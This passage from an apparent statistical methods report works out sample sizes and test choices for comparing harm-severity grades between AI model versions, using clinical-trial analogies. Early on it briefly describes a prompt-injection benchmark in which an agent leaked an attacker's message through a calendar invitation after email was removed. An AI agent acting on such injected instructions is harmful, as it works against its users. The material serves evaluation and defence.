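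Spotlighting's p is 0.470, so a rank test with enough episodes to detect the difference would indicate an improvement. It would not show that the number of episodes at L5 or L6 had risen from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley presents this rise as an example of a defence lowering the attack-success rate, here from 48% to 40%, while making the worst outcomes more common. The pattern is worth checking for, but two extra episodes out of 50 could easily be chance. The observed p is also only 0.6 standard deviations below 0.5.

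In medical trials, too, a test's power depends on the direction of the differences. Long, Wiegers and colleagues (2025), in *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes*, simulated a five-grade outcome. When a treatment shifted all patients the same way, an ordinal test had more power than a chi-squared test, which looks for any difference between the distributions. When benefits in some grades offset harm in others, the ordinal test detected the difference only 5% of the time, no more than its false-alarm rate. They also found that the rank test, the proportional-odds model and even the t-test have nearly the same power against a general shift. The sample size needed therefore depends more on how the harm is distributed than on which of these tests the evaluator picks.

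When outcomes in clinical trials spread over the scale, using the full scale can greatly reduce the sample needed. *The added value of ordinal analysis in clinical trials* found that the full outcome scale provided 2 to 2.5 times as much information as a two-way division in a large brain injury trial. *Ordinal outcome analysis improves the detection of between-hospital differences in outcome* cites earlier trial research in which the required sample fell by up to 40%.

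Trials that aim to prevent strokes and heart attacks are a closer match for a mostly harmless model, because most participants have no event. Woodhouse, Montgomery and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical reanalysis of vascular event outcomes in primary and secondary vascular prevention*, reanalysed 35 such trials with 254,223 participants. For strokes graded into four or more levels, ordinal methods tended to give smaller p-values than binary ones. With three levels, the two kinds of method did about equally well. They ranked the methods by p-value within each comparison, which shows which method tended to do better but not by how much. Their result is compatible with the small gain in Lachin's example.

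Detailed grading can be worthwhile even when it adds no statistical power. In another of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence removed risky tools such as email, and the benchmark recorded a fall in successful attacks from 40% to zero. Grading the 55 episodes on the severity scale revealed one L4 episode, which the benchmark had missed because it checked only for an email. The agent had sent the attacker's message by inviting an outside address to a calendar event.

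However, the grader has to be able to tell the grades apart. Three language models graded a sample of the episodes and agreed closely with the rule-based grades overall, but all three graded every L6 chain as L4. An evaluation that relied on them would have missed the outcomes that the top grade is meant to capture.

### Comparing only the unsafe answers

If harmless transcripts contribute so little, an evaluator might leave them out and compare only how severe the failures are. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports such a comparison. OpenAI's researchers gave 620 prompts related to biological risks to o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse dangerous requests, and to GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained to help as far as safety allows. A model then graded the harm in the answers as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on both how bad the harm could be and how likely it was.

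Among GPT-5's unsafe answers, 11.0% were moderately harmful and 3.7% highly harmful, a total of 14.7%. The total for o3 was 42.7%. With these two proportions, the formula gives a sample size of 80 unsafe answers, or 40 per version, for 80% power.

The evaluator still has to generate and check enough answers to find 40 unsafe ones. The study gives the failure rates on these prompts only in a chart, so the table lists several possible rates, using the same rate for both versions for simplicity. The last column shows how many answers per version the evaluator would need to instead compare the share of all answers that have moderate or high harm.

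| Share of answers that are unsafe | Answers per version to find 40 unsafe ones | Answers per version, comparing shares of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 270 |
| 10% | 400 | 557 |
| 5% | 800 | 1,132 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 5,729 |

The middle column gives averages, so an evaluator who wants to be fairly sure of finding 40 unsafe answers should plan to collect somewhat more. With one answer to each of the 620 prompts, a version would have to fail about 6.5% of the time to produce 40 unsafe answers. A safer new version also needs more answers than the old one. If the old version fails 20% of the time and the new one 5%, finding 40 unsafe answers from each takes about 200 answers from the old version and 800 from the new one.

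The shortcut therefore reduces the number of answers by about 25% to 30%. It saves far more compared with the rank test on all answers. Suppose both versions fail 10% of the time, and the grades are safe, unsafe with negligible or low harm, and unsafe with moderate or high harm. The difference in severity then changes p by only 0.0014, and the rank test needs about 180,000 answers per version. When failures are rare and equally common in both versions, the test has very little power to detect a difference in their severity.

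But the shortcut answers a different question, and it can give the wrong verdict on which version is safer. Consider an invented update that removes most mild failures and a few severe ones, with 1,000 answers from each version:

| Harm grade | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 900 | 964 |
| Mild | 80 | 20 |
| Severe | 20 | 16 |

The new version is safer at every severity threshold. It gives 36 harmful answers instead of 100, and 16 severe ones instead of 20. But the severe share of harmful answers rises from 20% to 44%, so a rank test on only the harmful answers gives p = 0.622, 2.9 standard deviations above 0.5, and wrongly indicates that the new version is worse. A rank test on all 2,000 answers gives p = 0.468, 5.6 standard deviations below 0.5, and indicates an improvement.

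The error comes from selection. The update changed which answers count as harmful, so the harmful answers from the two versions are not comparable samples. Vaccine researchers face the same problem when they compare the severity of illness only among people who became infected. Callegaro, Curran and Matthews (2020), in *Burden‐of‐illness vaccine efficacy*, warn that this comparison can make a harmful vaccine look beneficial if it causes many extra infections with little pain. Similarly, an update that adds many mild failures would reduce the average severity of failures while making the model less safe.

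This bias arises only when the evaluator selects based on the answers. Selecting difficult prompts in advance doesn't cause it, because both versions still answer all of them.

OpenAI's comparison is not misleading in this way. The researchers report that GPT-5 was also substantially safer than o3 on the biorisk prompts. If GPT-5 failed less often and a smaller share of its failures were serious, then serious failures also made up a smaller share of all its answers. For their larger set of ChatGPT prompts, the researchers also publish the severity grades as shares of all answers, so readers can check this directly.

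### Keeping every answer in the comparison

The simplest remedy is to give every harmless answer the lowest grade and analyse all the answers. This adds little grading work, because evaluators already have to identify the unsafe answers before comparing their severity, and only those need a detailed grade. Evaluators need to decide in advance whether answers that break the rules but cause negligible harm should share the lowest grade with safe answers.

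When all answers are included, the rank test on all grades mainly detects a change in the failure rate. If serious failures are the main concern, it is better to compare the share of all answers that are moderately or highly harmful. At a 10% failure rate, this comparison would need 557 answers per version to detect the biorisk difference, instead of 180,000. It ignores changes below the cutoff, so the evaluator should choose the cutoff before seeing the results.

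Callegaro and colleagues compared several ways of combining the frequency and severity of illness. One, a burden-of-illness score, gives uninfected people zero and averages the severity scores over everyone. Applied to harm grades, the score would depend on the number assigned to each grade, as any average would.

Another method, the rank-based chop-lump test, removes all the zeros from the group that has fewer of them, then removes zeros making up the same share of the other group. In the invented example, it removes 900 harmless answers from each version. The old version is left with 80 mild and 20 severe answers, and the new one with 64 harmless, 20 mild and 16 severe. The remaining answers give p = 0.224, again favouring the new version. Because the number of zeros removed depends on the data, the analyst finds the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the version labels and rerunning the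 whole procedure, including the removal.

A two-part analysis tests frequency and severity separately, then combines the results. *Two-part permutation tests for DNA methylation and microarray data* describes Lachenbruch's version, which adds the squares of two test statistics. One statistic compares the proportions of zeros, and the other compares the positive values, for example with a rank test. *Application of Two-Part Statistics for Comparison of Sequence Variant Counts* uses the same combination for genetic data. In large samples, the sum must exceed 5.99 to be significant at the 5% level.

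If two versions fail equally often, the two-part test needs about 49 unsafe answers per version to detect the biorisk difference, compared with 40 for the severity test alone. The two-part test needs more because it also tests for a change in the failure rate. At a 10% failure rate, getting 49 unsafe answers takes about 490 answers per version.

Callegaro and colleagues' simulations show how much the best choice depends on the kind of change. Each simulated trial had 858 people per group, and 15% of the unvaccinated group became infected. The table gives the power for the same reduction in pain, with and without a reduction in infections. The two-part method here is Fisher's, which combines p-values instead of squared statistics.

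| Method | Less pain, same number of infections | Less pain, 30% fewer infections |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rates only | 2% | 80% |
| Severity among the infected only | 56% | 50% |
| Burden-of-illness score (t-test) | 11% | 91% |
| Chop-lump test with ranks | 21% | 92% |
| Fisher's two-part method | 43% | 91% |

When infections and pain both fall, the three methods that use everyone's results perform almost equally well. When only pain falls, the two-part method retains much more power than the other two. But it still has the selection problem, because one of its parts compares only infected people. Callegaro and colleagues point out that Fisher's method can therefore also favour a vaccine that causes more infections with low pain.

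Lachenbruch's sum has a related weakness, because squaring removes the direction of each part. In the invented example, the fall in failures contributes 32.3 and the higher severity among the remaining failures contributes 8.1. The total of 40.4 is far above the threshold, but it doesn't show that the two parts are changes in opposite directions. An evaluator who uses a two-part test should report the direction of each part and the total number of severe answers. In the example that number falls from 20 to 16, so the higher severity among failures doesn't mean that severe harm has become more common.

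## Populations with unequal spread: does the best split follow the variance ratio?

In the rat and kidney examples, the best split was within two percentage points of even. But an update can also make a model more erratic, so that it gives more harmless answers and also more severe ones. When groups differ in spread like this, researchers who compare averages sample more from the more variable group. Doing so barely reduces the number of transcripts needed for the rank test, but it can reduce the number needed for the Brunner-Munzel test by more than a fifth.

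### The rule for averages

Suppose the old version's scores have standard deviation s₁ and the new version's s₂. The difference between the two sample means then has variance

s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂

One more transcript from the old version reduces the first term by about s₁²/n₁², and one more from the new version reduces the second by about s₂²/n₂². If these reductions differ, moving a transcript to the group with the larger reduction lowers the total. The best split makes the two reductions equal, so each group's sample size is proportional to its standard deviation, and the old version's share is t = s₁/(s₁ + s₂). Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

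With standard deviations of 1 and 3, the best split is 25/75. For 100 transcripts, the variance of the estimated difference is 1/25 + 9/75 = 0.16. An even split gives 1/50 + 9/50 = 0.20, so it needs 25% more transcripts for the same precision. For a standard deviation ratio r, an even split multiplies the required total by 2(1 + r²)/(1 + r)². As Phaibulpanich points out, this factor stays close to 1 for moderate ratios. An even split needs 4% more transcripts at a ratio of 1.5 and 11% more at a ratio of 2, and it never more than doubles the total.

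The same rule applies to Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, provided the samples are large enough. *Optimum allocation of treatments for Welch's test in equivalence assessment* (Dette and Munk, 1997) found that the rule no longer gives the best split when the two groups together have 25 observations or fewer.

The rule also requires the planner to know the ratio in advance. If the planner has it backwards and takes 75 transcripts from the less variable version, the variance in the example is 0.373, more than twice the minimum. *Efficient Experimental Design for the Behrens-Fisher Problem with Application to Bioassay* (Dette and O'Brien, 2004) shows that a misjudged ratio can greatly reduce power, and recommends a split that does reasonably well across a range of plausible ratios.

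Suppose the new version's standard deviation could be anywhere from one to three times the old version's. Taking 25% of the transcripts from the old version would require a third more transcripts than the best split if the standard deviations were equal. An even split would require 25% more than the best split if the ratio were 3. Taking 37.5% from the old version would require at most 7% more than the best split for any ratio in that range.

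For harm grades, the rule has a more basic problem, because the standard deviations depend on the numbers used to label the grades. Suppose half of the old version's transcripts are at grade 1 and half at grade 4, while the new version's are evenly divided between grades 3 and 5. With the labels 1 to 5, the standard deviations are 1.5 and 1, so under the rule the old version should supply 60% of the transcripts. With the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, the standard deviations are 7.5 and 17, so the old version should supply 31%.

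Placements avoid this problem because they are the same under either set of labels. The old version's placements are 0 and 0.5, and the new version's are 0.5 and 1. Both sets have a standard deviation of 0.25, so κ is 1.

### Why the rank test's best split is close to even

In Happ and colleagues' sample-size formula, the split affects both the false-alarm term, which contains the null variance σ², and the term for missed shifts, which contains the placement variances σ₁² and σ₂². Setting the derivative of N to zero gives an equation for the best split. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, it is

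1.96·σ·(1 − 2t)·√(t·σ₂² + (1 − t)·σ₁²) = 0.84·(t²·σ₂² − (1 − t)²·σ₁²)

The left side is zero at t = 1/2, and the right side is zero at t = σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂) = 1/(1 + κ), which is Neyman allocation applied to placements. If κ is above 1, the two sides can be equal only when t is between these values. The best split therefore gives more transcripts to the version with more variable placements, but fewer than Neyman allocation would.

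Happ and colleagues conclude that κ mainly determines the best split. The null variance doesn't affect which version should get more transcripts, but a larger null variance moves the best split closer to even because σ multiplies the left side of the equation. Their conclusion that the null variance has no influence on the best split is therefore too strong.

The best split also depends on the target power. At 50% power, the 0.84 becomes zero and the best split is exactly even, whatever κ is. In one of Happ and colleagues' simulations, κ was 1.53, so Neyman allocation would have given the first group 39.5% of the observations. The best share for that group was 48.9% at 60% power, 47.0% at 80% and 45.4% at 95%. Reaching 80% power took 102.8 observations with the best split and 103.1 with equal groups.

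Bürkner, Doebler and Holling (2017), in *Optimal design of the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-test*, prove that equal groups are exactly best for two symmetric, continuous distributions with the same shape but different centres, when samples are large enough for the normal approximation. Flipping the scale around the midpoint between the centres turns each distribution into the other. The two sets of placements are therefore mirror images and have the same variance, so only t(1 − t) depends on the split, and it is largest at one half.

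Happ and colleagues show that an even split is best when the two distributions mirror each other, and that neither needs to be symmetric. For example, the old version's answers might be 60% harmless, 30% mild and 10% severe, and the new version's 10% harmless, 30% mild and 60% severe.

When κ is 1, the extra transcripts required by an uneven split follow from a formula that Bürkner and colleagues derive:

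extra share of transcripts = 1/(4t(1 − t)) − 1

| Split | Extra transcripts | Total needed to match 300 split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 4% | 313 |
| 70/30 | 19% | 358 |
| 80/20 | 56% | 469 |
| 90/10 | 178% | 834 |

A 60/40 split therefore loses little precision. The loss rises steeply beyond 70/30, and an evaluator needs a good reason to accept it, such as a large difference in what the two versions' transcripts cost to grade.

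Bürkner and colleagues compared equal groups with the best split numerically in cases their proof doesn't cover. For normal distributions with standard deviation ratios from 1/3 to 3, equal groups needed at most 4% more observations than the best split with the rank test, but up to 24% more with Welch's t-test. In their comparisons of skewed distributions, equal groups needed at most 2% more with the rank test. One example came from a study of 67 cancer patients, in which scores for avoiding thoughts of the illness were skewed among those who recovered but fairly symmetric among those who didn't. The best split was about 45/55, and equal groups needed 1% more observations.

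They stress that they could examine only some of the infinitely many pairs of distributions, so other pairs might favour an uneven split more strongly. Phaibulpanich's second example is a useful extreme check. The old version's answers are all mildly harmful and the new version's never are, so the old version's placements don't vary and κ is infinite. Even so, the rank test's best split is about 43/57, which reduces the total only from 167 to 165.

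### When the less variable group should get more

Bürkner and colleagues found that, for normal distributions with unequal variances, the best split did not always favour the more variable population, which they call surprising. This seems to contradict Happ and colleagues, but Happ and colleagues' result requires power above 50%, and their formulas suggest that the opposite split is best when power is lower.

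We can check this from the settings Bürkner and colleagues published. They used 50 observations and a one-sided test at the 5% level. One population had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other had mean 0.75 and a standard deviation ranging from 1/3 to 3. The table gives the power with equal groups and the best share for the wider population, calculated with their variance formula. The last row repeats one case with 200 observations.

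| Standard deviations | Observations | Power with equal groups | Best share for the wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 1 | 50 | 96% | 62% |
| 2 and 1 | 50 | 48% | 50% |
| 3 and 1 | 50 | 31% | 42% |
| 3 and 1 | 200 | 73% | 56% |

The condition explains the pattern, because it implies that the wider population should get more observations when the power is above 50% and fewer when it is below. A larger sample has more power, so the condition also explains why the best share for the wider population rose with the sample size in one of Bürkner and colleagues' series.

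The reversal occurs because, below 50% power, the true p falls short of the test's threshold. The test then detects the shift only when chance pushes the estimate past the threshold, which is more likely when the estimate is less precise. No evaluator should plan a study with such low power. With a target of 80% or 90%, the version with the more variable placements should get slightly more transcripts.

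### Two populations with the same centre

Two normal distributions show how much the best split depends on the test. Suppose severity has the same mean in both versions, but a standard deviation of 1 in the old version and 3 in the new one. Most old transcripts fall near the middle of the new version's wide distribution, so their placements cluster around 0.5. Many new transcripts are either milder or more severe than nearly all old ones, so their placements are close to 0 or 1.

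When the two versions have equal centres, each version's placement variance is arcsin(w)/(2π), where w is its share of the sum of the two variances. Here w is 1/10 for the old version and 9/10 for the new one, so the placement variances are 0.0159 and 0.1782, and the placement standard deviations are 0.126 and 0.422. Their ratio, κ, is 3.34, somewhat larger than the ratio of 3 between the original standard deviations.

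Since p is exactly 0.5, there is no shift to detect. The planning question is which split would be best for detecting a small one, and the answer depends on how the test estimates its own margin of error. The rank test uses the null variance. The Brunner-Munzel test instead estimates both placement variances from the data, so the variance in its threshold is

σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂

This has the same form as the variance of a difference in means, so Neyman allocation applies, with placement standard deviations in place of the original ones. In large samples, the best share for the old version is exactly 1/(1 + κ) at any significance level or power.

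The next table compares the three tests for a small shift at a 5% significance level and 80% power. The brackets show how many more transcripts an even split needs than the best split.

| Ratio of standard deviations | κ | Best split, Welch's t-test | Best split, Brunner-Munzel test | Best split, rank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 40/60 (4%) | 39/61 (5%) | 47/53 (0.4%) |
| 2 | 2.15 | 33/67 (11%) | 32/68 (13%) | 45/55 (1%) |
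| 3 | 3.34 | 25/75 (25%) | 23/77 (29%) | 43/57 (2%) |

For the Brunner-Munzel test, the best split closely follows the ratio of the placement variances. For normal distributions with the same centre, this is close to the ratio of the original variances, but in general the two ratios can be very different, as the example with grades 1, 3, 4 and 5 showed.

### How the null variance limits the gain

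The difference between the two rank-based tests comes from their thresholds. With 1,000 transcripts from the normal example, moving from an even split to 23/77 reduces the standard deviation of the estimate of p from 0.0197 to 0.0173. The Brunner-Munzel threshold's distance from 0.5 falls with it, from 0.039 to 0.034.

The rank test's threshold instead rises from 0.036 to 0.043. It depends on the split only through t(1 − t), as though both versions contributed equally to the uncertainty, so any uneven split raises it. This increase more than cancels the gain in precision.

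The fixed null variance also affects the false-alarm rate, because when p is 0.5 but the spreads differ, the estimate can vary more or less than that variance implies. The table's second column gives the rank test's false-alarm rate for the two normal distributions with equal centres. The last two columns give the number of transcripts needed for 80% power when the new version's centre is 0.4 higher, which makes p 0.55.

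| Split (old/new) | False alarms, rank test | Total, rank test | Total, Brunner-Munzel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75/25 | 13% | 1,639 | 2,280 |
| 50/50 | 7% | 1,094 | 1,206 |
| 43/57 | 5% | 1,073 | 1,086 |
| 25/75 | 2% | 1,248 | 936 |

With an even split, the rank test seems to need 112 fewer transcripts than the Brunner-Munzel test, but only because it allows more false alarms than the planner intended. When three quarters of the transcripts come from the version with the wider spread, the rank test's false-alarm rate is 2%, lower than intended, and it needs a third more transcripts than the Brunner-Munzel test.

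Taking three quarters of the transcripts from the version with the narrower spread is the worst choice for both tests. It raises the required total and, with the rank test, more than doubles the false-alarm rate. An evaluator could easily end up with this split if they have many transcripts from the old version and only a few from a new version whose scores vary more.

Brunner and Munzel (2000), in *The Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem*, found the same pattern in simulations with normal, skewed, two-peaked and discrete distributions. One population's variance was up to ten times the other's. At a nominal 5% level, the rank test's actual false-alarm rate ranged from 2.8% to 12.2%. The rate was too low when the larger sample came from the more variable population and too high when it came from the less variable one. Larger samples didn't remove the error, because it depends on the ratio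 of the variances and the ratio of the sample sizes.

These rejections are false alarms only if the null hypothesis is p = 0.5 rather than identical distributions. Evaluators usually want to know whether the new version tends to be worse, so these false alarms matter to them.

### Limits on the error with equal groups

With equal groups, the rank test's false-alarm rate at a nominal 5% is at most about 14% in large samples. Phaibulpanich proves that, for an even split and any two distributions of ordered grades, the true variance of the estimated p is at most 16/9 of the tie-corrected null variance. The true standard deviation is therefore at most 4/3 of the value used in the rank test, so a threshold meant to lie 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5 lies at least 1.47 away.

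The worst case occurs when one version always gives mildly harmful answers and the other gives harmless and severe answers equally often. Without ties, the largest possible variance ratio is 3/2, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 11%. Two normal distributions with the same centre approach this limit as one becomes much wider than the other.

Uneven splits have no such limit. If three quarters of the transcripts come from the version that is always mild, Phaibulpanich's formula gives a variance ratio of 3.9, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 32%. The rate keeps rising as that version's share grows. This is a stronger reason for equal groups than the small difference in sample size, because an evaluator rarely knows in advance how an update will change the spread.

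The limit also explains a figure in Phaibulpanich's second example, where the old version is always mild and p is 0.625. The 235 transcripts needed with an even split are for the Brunner-Munzel test. Happ and colleagues' formula gives only 167 for the rank test, but that number relies on a threshold that is too low for distributions of this shape.

### Using the Brunner-Munzel test

The Brunner-Munzel statistic is the estimated p minus 0.5, divided by its estimated standard deviation. Oku (2026), in *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation*, explains the variance with a table that has a row for each old transcript and a column for each new one. A cell is 1 if the new transcript is worse, ½ if the two tie and 0 if the old one is worse. Drawing a replacement for one old transcript would change only its row, and the variation among the existing row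 totals indicates how large that change would typically be. The variation among the column totals does the same for the new transcripts. Adding up the effects of replacing each transcript in turn gives the variance.

Brunner and Munzel apply the test to pain scores from 1 to 5 after surgery, for 14 women who received a treatment and 11 who did not. Of the treated women, eleven scored 1, two scored 2 and one scored 4. Of the control group, three scored 1, one scored 2, four scored 3, two scored 4 and one scored 5. If every control patient is paired with every treated one, the control patient has the higher score in a proportion p = 0.789 of the pairs, counting ties as half, so the control patients tended to have more pain.

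The placements have standard deviations of 0.187 in the treated group and 0.257 in the control group. The estimated variance of p is therefore 0.187²/14 + 0.257²/11 = 0.0085, and its standard deviation is 0.092. The estimate of p is 0.289 above 0.5, or 3.14 standard deviations. Brunner and Munzel report a p of 0.792 and a statistic of 3.24, both slightly higher than their listed scores give, but the conclusion is the same. With the tie-corrected null variance, the standard deviation would be 0.105 and p would be 2.7 standard deviations above 0.5.

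In small samples, the estimated placement variances are uncertain. Brunner and Munzel allow for this by comparing the statistic with a t-distribution rather than a normal one, as Welch's t-test does. With at least ten observations per group, this adjustment kept the false-alarm rate between 4.6% and 5.7% in the simulations where the rank test's rate had ranged from 2.8% to 12.2%.

Oku suggests considering a permutation version of the Brunner-Munzel test when either group has fewer than ten transcripts. This version finds the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the model-version labels and recalculating the whole statistic, including its standard deviation. In Oku's simulations with very small samples, the ordinary test tended to produce too many false alarms. The permutation version tended to produce too few in two of the three settings and came closer to the target rate than the ordinary test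 in the third.

The ordinary test also fails when the two sets of grades don't overlap. Both estimated variances are then zero, so the software can't calculate the statistic unless it substitutes a small positive value.

Oku also describes a newer alternative, the C² test, which uses an unbiased estimate of the variance. Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner, who developed it, found that it outperformed the Brunner-Munzel test in a wide range of conditions with at least 15 observations per group. It kept an accurate false-alarm rate even at a 0.5% significance level, where the Brunner-Munzel test does not. This could help an evaluator who tests many harm categories at once and therefore needs a strict significance level for each.

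### How uneven placements are in practice

Using the Brunner-Munzel test's best split matters less in practice than at a κ of 3.3, because ordinal data from real trials are usually much closer to balance. Phaibulpanich calculated the placement standard deviations for five comparisons from published trials in stroke, arthritis and pain after surgery. In the stroke trial, with 3,035 patients, their ratio was 0.954, and equal groups needed less than 0.1% more patients than the best split. The most uneven comparison was a pain study of 41 patients, where the ratio was 1.88 and equal groups needed 9.3% more patients.

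Phaibulpanich also generated 4,711 scenarios from realistic outcome distributions, most of them with treatments that shifted patients along the scale. The ratio stayed between 0.60 and 1.35, and the loss from using equal groups never exceeded 6.4%. Five trials are a small sample, and an update that makes a model safer on some prompts and more dangerous on others could produce a ratio further from 1 than a typical drug does.

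An evaluator who suspects such a change can estimate κ from a pilot with grades from both versions. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate, though, and acting on it can backfire. If a pilot suggests a κ of 2 and the evaluator chooses a 33/67 split, the Brunner-Munzel test needs 10% fewer transcripts than with equal groups if the estimate is right:

| True κ | Change in the total from using 33/67 instead of 50/50 |
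|---|---|
| 3 | 17.5% fewer |
| 2 | 10% fewer |
| 1 | 12.5% more |
| 0.5 | 35% more |

The possible loss is larger than the possible gain, so an uneven split makes sense only when the pilot is large enough to rule out a κ near or below 1.

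## Seizure counts and rare catastrophes: heavy-tailed measures of harm

Some measures of harm are amounts instead of grades, such as the money a user loses or the number of people affected. These amounts often have a heavy tail, meaning a few values are far larger than the rest. The rank test works well on such data when an update changes harm throughout the distribution. But when an update changes only the rarest and worst outcomes, the test can need hundreds of times more transcripts than a comparison of how often those outcomes occur.

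### Halving the number of seizures

Happ and colleagues use the seizure counts of 28 patients on placebo to plan a trial of an epilepsy drug. The counts range from 0 to 29. The median is 5, but four patients had more than 20 seizures, which raises the mean to 7.9.

The planners want to detect a drug that halves each patient's count. They reject a model in which the drug lowers every count by the same number, because two fewer seizures would be a great improvement for someone who has three but would hardly help someone who has 20. A fixed reduction can also be impossible. Halving lowers the average by 4.2 seizures, and 12 of the 28 patients had fewer than that to begin with. The same problem arises with harm scores, since a safeguard could plausibly halve every loss but not reduce every loss by $500.

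The second distribution is made by halving each count and rounding down. The relative effect p is 0.273, and the sample-size formula gives 46.6 patients for 80% power, which rounds up to 48 for two equal groups. In simulations, 48 patients gave 80.2% power. Noether's formula gives 52 patients and 84.2% power. The excess is small because seizure counts tie much less often than harm grades.

A t-test on the same two distributions would need about 62 patients. The best splits for the two tests also lean in opposite directions. The standard deviation is 7.4 seizures on placebo and 3.7 on the drug, so the allocation rule for means would put two thirds of the patients on placebo. The placement standard deviations are 0.235 and 0.270, which gives a κ of 1.15, so the best split for the rank test puts slightly more patients on the drug, 24 against 23. Using the two-thirds split for the rank test would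 raise the number of patients needed from 47 to 54.

### Relative efficiency

Asymptotic relative efficiency is a general way to compare the t-test with the rank test. *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π Result"* (Hallin, Swan and Verdebout, 2013) defines it as the number of observations the t-test needs to match the rank test's power against a small shift, divided by the number the rank test uses, in the limit of large samples. A value above 1 means that the rank test needs fewer observations.

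| Shape of the distribution | Efficiency of the rank test | t-test observations that match 100 in the rank test |
|---|---|---|
| Parabola (no tails) | 0.864 | 86 |
| Normal | 0.955 | 96 |
| Logistic (slightly heavier tails) | 1.10 | 110 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, heavier tails) | 1.5 | 150 |
| Cauchy (infinite variance) | no finite value | no number is enough |

The normal, logistic and Laplace values come from Moriyama and Maesono (2017), in *Smoothed nonparametric two-sample tests*. Their formulas for the power of each test also show what drives the ratio. For a distribution with density f, the efficiency is

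12 × variance × (∫f²)²

The variance affects the t-test, which detects a shift more easily when the shift is large compared with the standard deviation. The rank test depends on the integral ∫f², the average height of the density curve at a randomly drawn value, which is larger when the values are packed more tightly. A small shift d changes p by about d·∫f², because more pairs change order when the values lie close together.

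A few extreme scores inflate the variance but barely change how closely most scores cluster. Suppose 99% of scores come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the other 1% come from one with the same mean and standard deviation 10. Compared with purely normal scores, the t-test then needs about twice as many observations, while the rank test needs only 3.5% more. The rank test's efficiency relative to the t-test therefore rises from 0.955 to 1.84.

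Hodges and Lehmann proved the lower bound of 0.864 in 1956. It holds for every distribution with a finite variance, as *A remark on the ARE between Wilcoxon's and van der Waerden's scores* (2011) points out. In the worst case, an evaluator who chooses the rank test wastes 13.6% of the observations, while the possible gain has no upper limit. Bürkner and colleagues add that the rank test is more efficient for many skewed distributions, however large the samples.

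With the heaviest tails, the median test does better than the rank test, even though it uses less of the data. It only counts how many values in each group lie above the median of the pooled sample. Moriyama and Maesono put its efficiency relative to the rank test at 1.33 for Cauchy data but 0.67 for normal data.

All these figures assume that every score shifts by the same amount, so they don't apply to an update that changes only the extremes.

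### Infinite and badly estimated variances

The usual sample size for comparing means is proportional to the variance, so no finite sample size exists when the variance is infinite. For example, the average of 1,000 values from a Cauchy distribution is exactly as variable as a single value, so averaging more values doesn't improve the estimate. Hallin and colleagues warn that efficiency relative to the t-test is meaningful only where the t-test is valid, which rules out this case. The rank test still has a finite sample size. For a shift of half the interquartile range, Noether's formula gives a total of about 120 Cauchy observations.

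Real scores have finite variances, because losses and casualties have some maximum. But a pilot may estimate the variance so badly that this hardly helps the planner. If the highest count in the epilepsy data had been 2,900 instead of 29, and the drug again halved every count, the t-test would require about 1,840 patients in total instead of 62, while the rank test would require 50 instead of 48. If a pilot happens to miss the extreme patients, the planned study will instead be far too small.

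Splitting the sample by estimated standard deviations is risky for the same reason. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) calculates how different the two true standard deviations must be before dividing the main sample according to pilot estimates beats an even split. With normal data and a pilot of 20, the even split is better whenever the ratio of the true standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With a strongly skewed distribution (chi-squared with one degree of freedom), that range widens to 0.49–2.22. With a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, the even split is better between 0.50 and 2.15 even when the pilot is 50.

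This happens because a small pilot may catch an extreme value in one group and none in the other. The first group then seems much more variable and receives most of the main sample. Cai and Rafi prove that the estimated split can at best halve the variance that an even split would give, but can increase it without limit.

Placements limit this damage because their variance can't exceed 1/4 and no single transcript can dominate it. An evaluator who uses a rank test on heavy-tailed scores can therefore divide the transcripts between the two versions in the same way as for harm grades, either equally or according to κ.

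### When only the catastrophes change

The rank test's resistance to extreme values becomes a weakness when those values are what matters. In an invented example, an update doubles the rate of catastrophic answers from 0.1% to 0.2%. All other answers do trivial harm, which varies continuously and has the same distribution in both versions.

Every catastrophe outranks every trivial harm, so p exceeds 0.5 by half the difference between the two rates:

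p − ½ = ½ × (0.002 − 0.001) = 0.0005

With no ties, Noether's formula gives the total for 80% power:

N = 7.85 / (12 × 0.25 × 0.0005²) ≈ 10.5 million transcripts

A direct comparison of the two catastrophe rates needs about 23,500 transcripts per version, or 47,000 in total. The rank test needs 220 times as many.

Both methods rely on the same difference in catastrophe rates, so the gap between them comes entirely from noise. Without ties, the null variance is 1/12, and almost all of it comes from ranking the trivial harms against each other, which makes the catastrophes hard to detect. If the evaluator gives all the trivial harms the same grade, they tie, the null variance falls to 0.00037, and the rank test becomes a comparison of two proportions.

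Expected harm, the average over all answers, can change a lot while p barely changes. Suppose a catastrophe is 100,000 times as bad as the average trivial harm. The old version's average is then about 101 units per answer and the new version's about 201, so expected harm doubles while p goes from 0.5 to 0.5005. If each catastrophe also became ten times as bad, expected harm would rise about tenfold more. This would hardly affect the rank test, because only two pairs in a million contain two catastrophes.

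The test can even indicate an improvement when total harm has risen. If the update also made trivial harms slightly milder, so that p fell to 0.49, a rank test on about 26,000 transcripts would have 80% power to find an improvement. That finding would be correct about typical answers but not about total harm.

Rates this low are realistic. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how conversations with AI assistants can disempower users, for example by distorting their view of reality. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment it measures, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential. The study estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. An evaluator would need about 31,000 conversations per version to detect a doubling of that rate.

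### Comparing rates above a threshold

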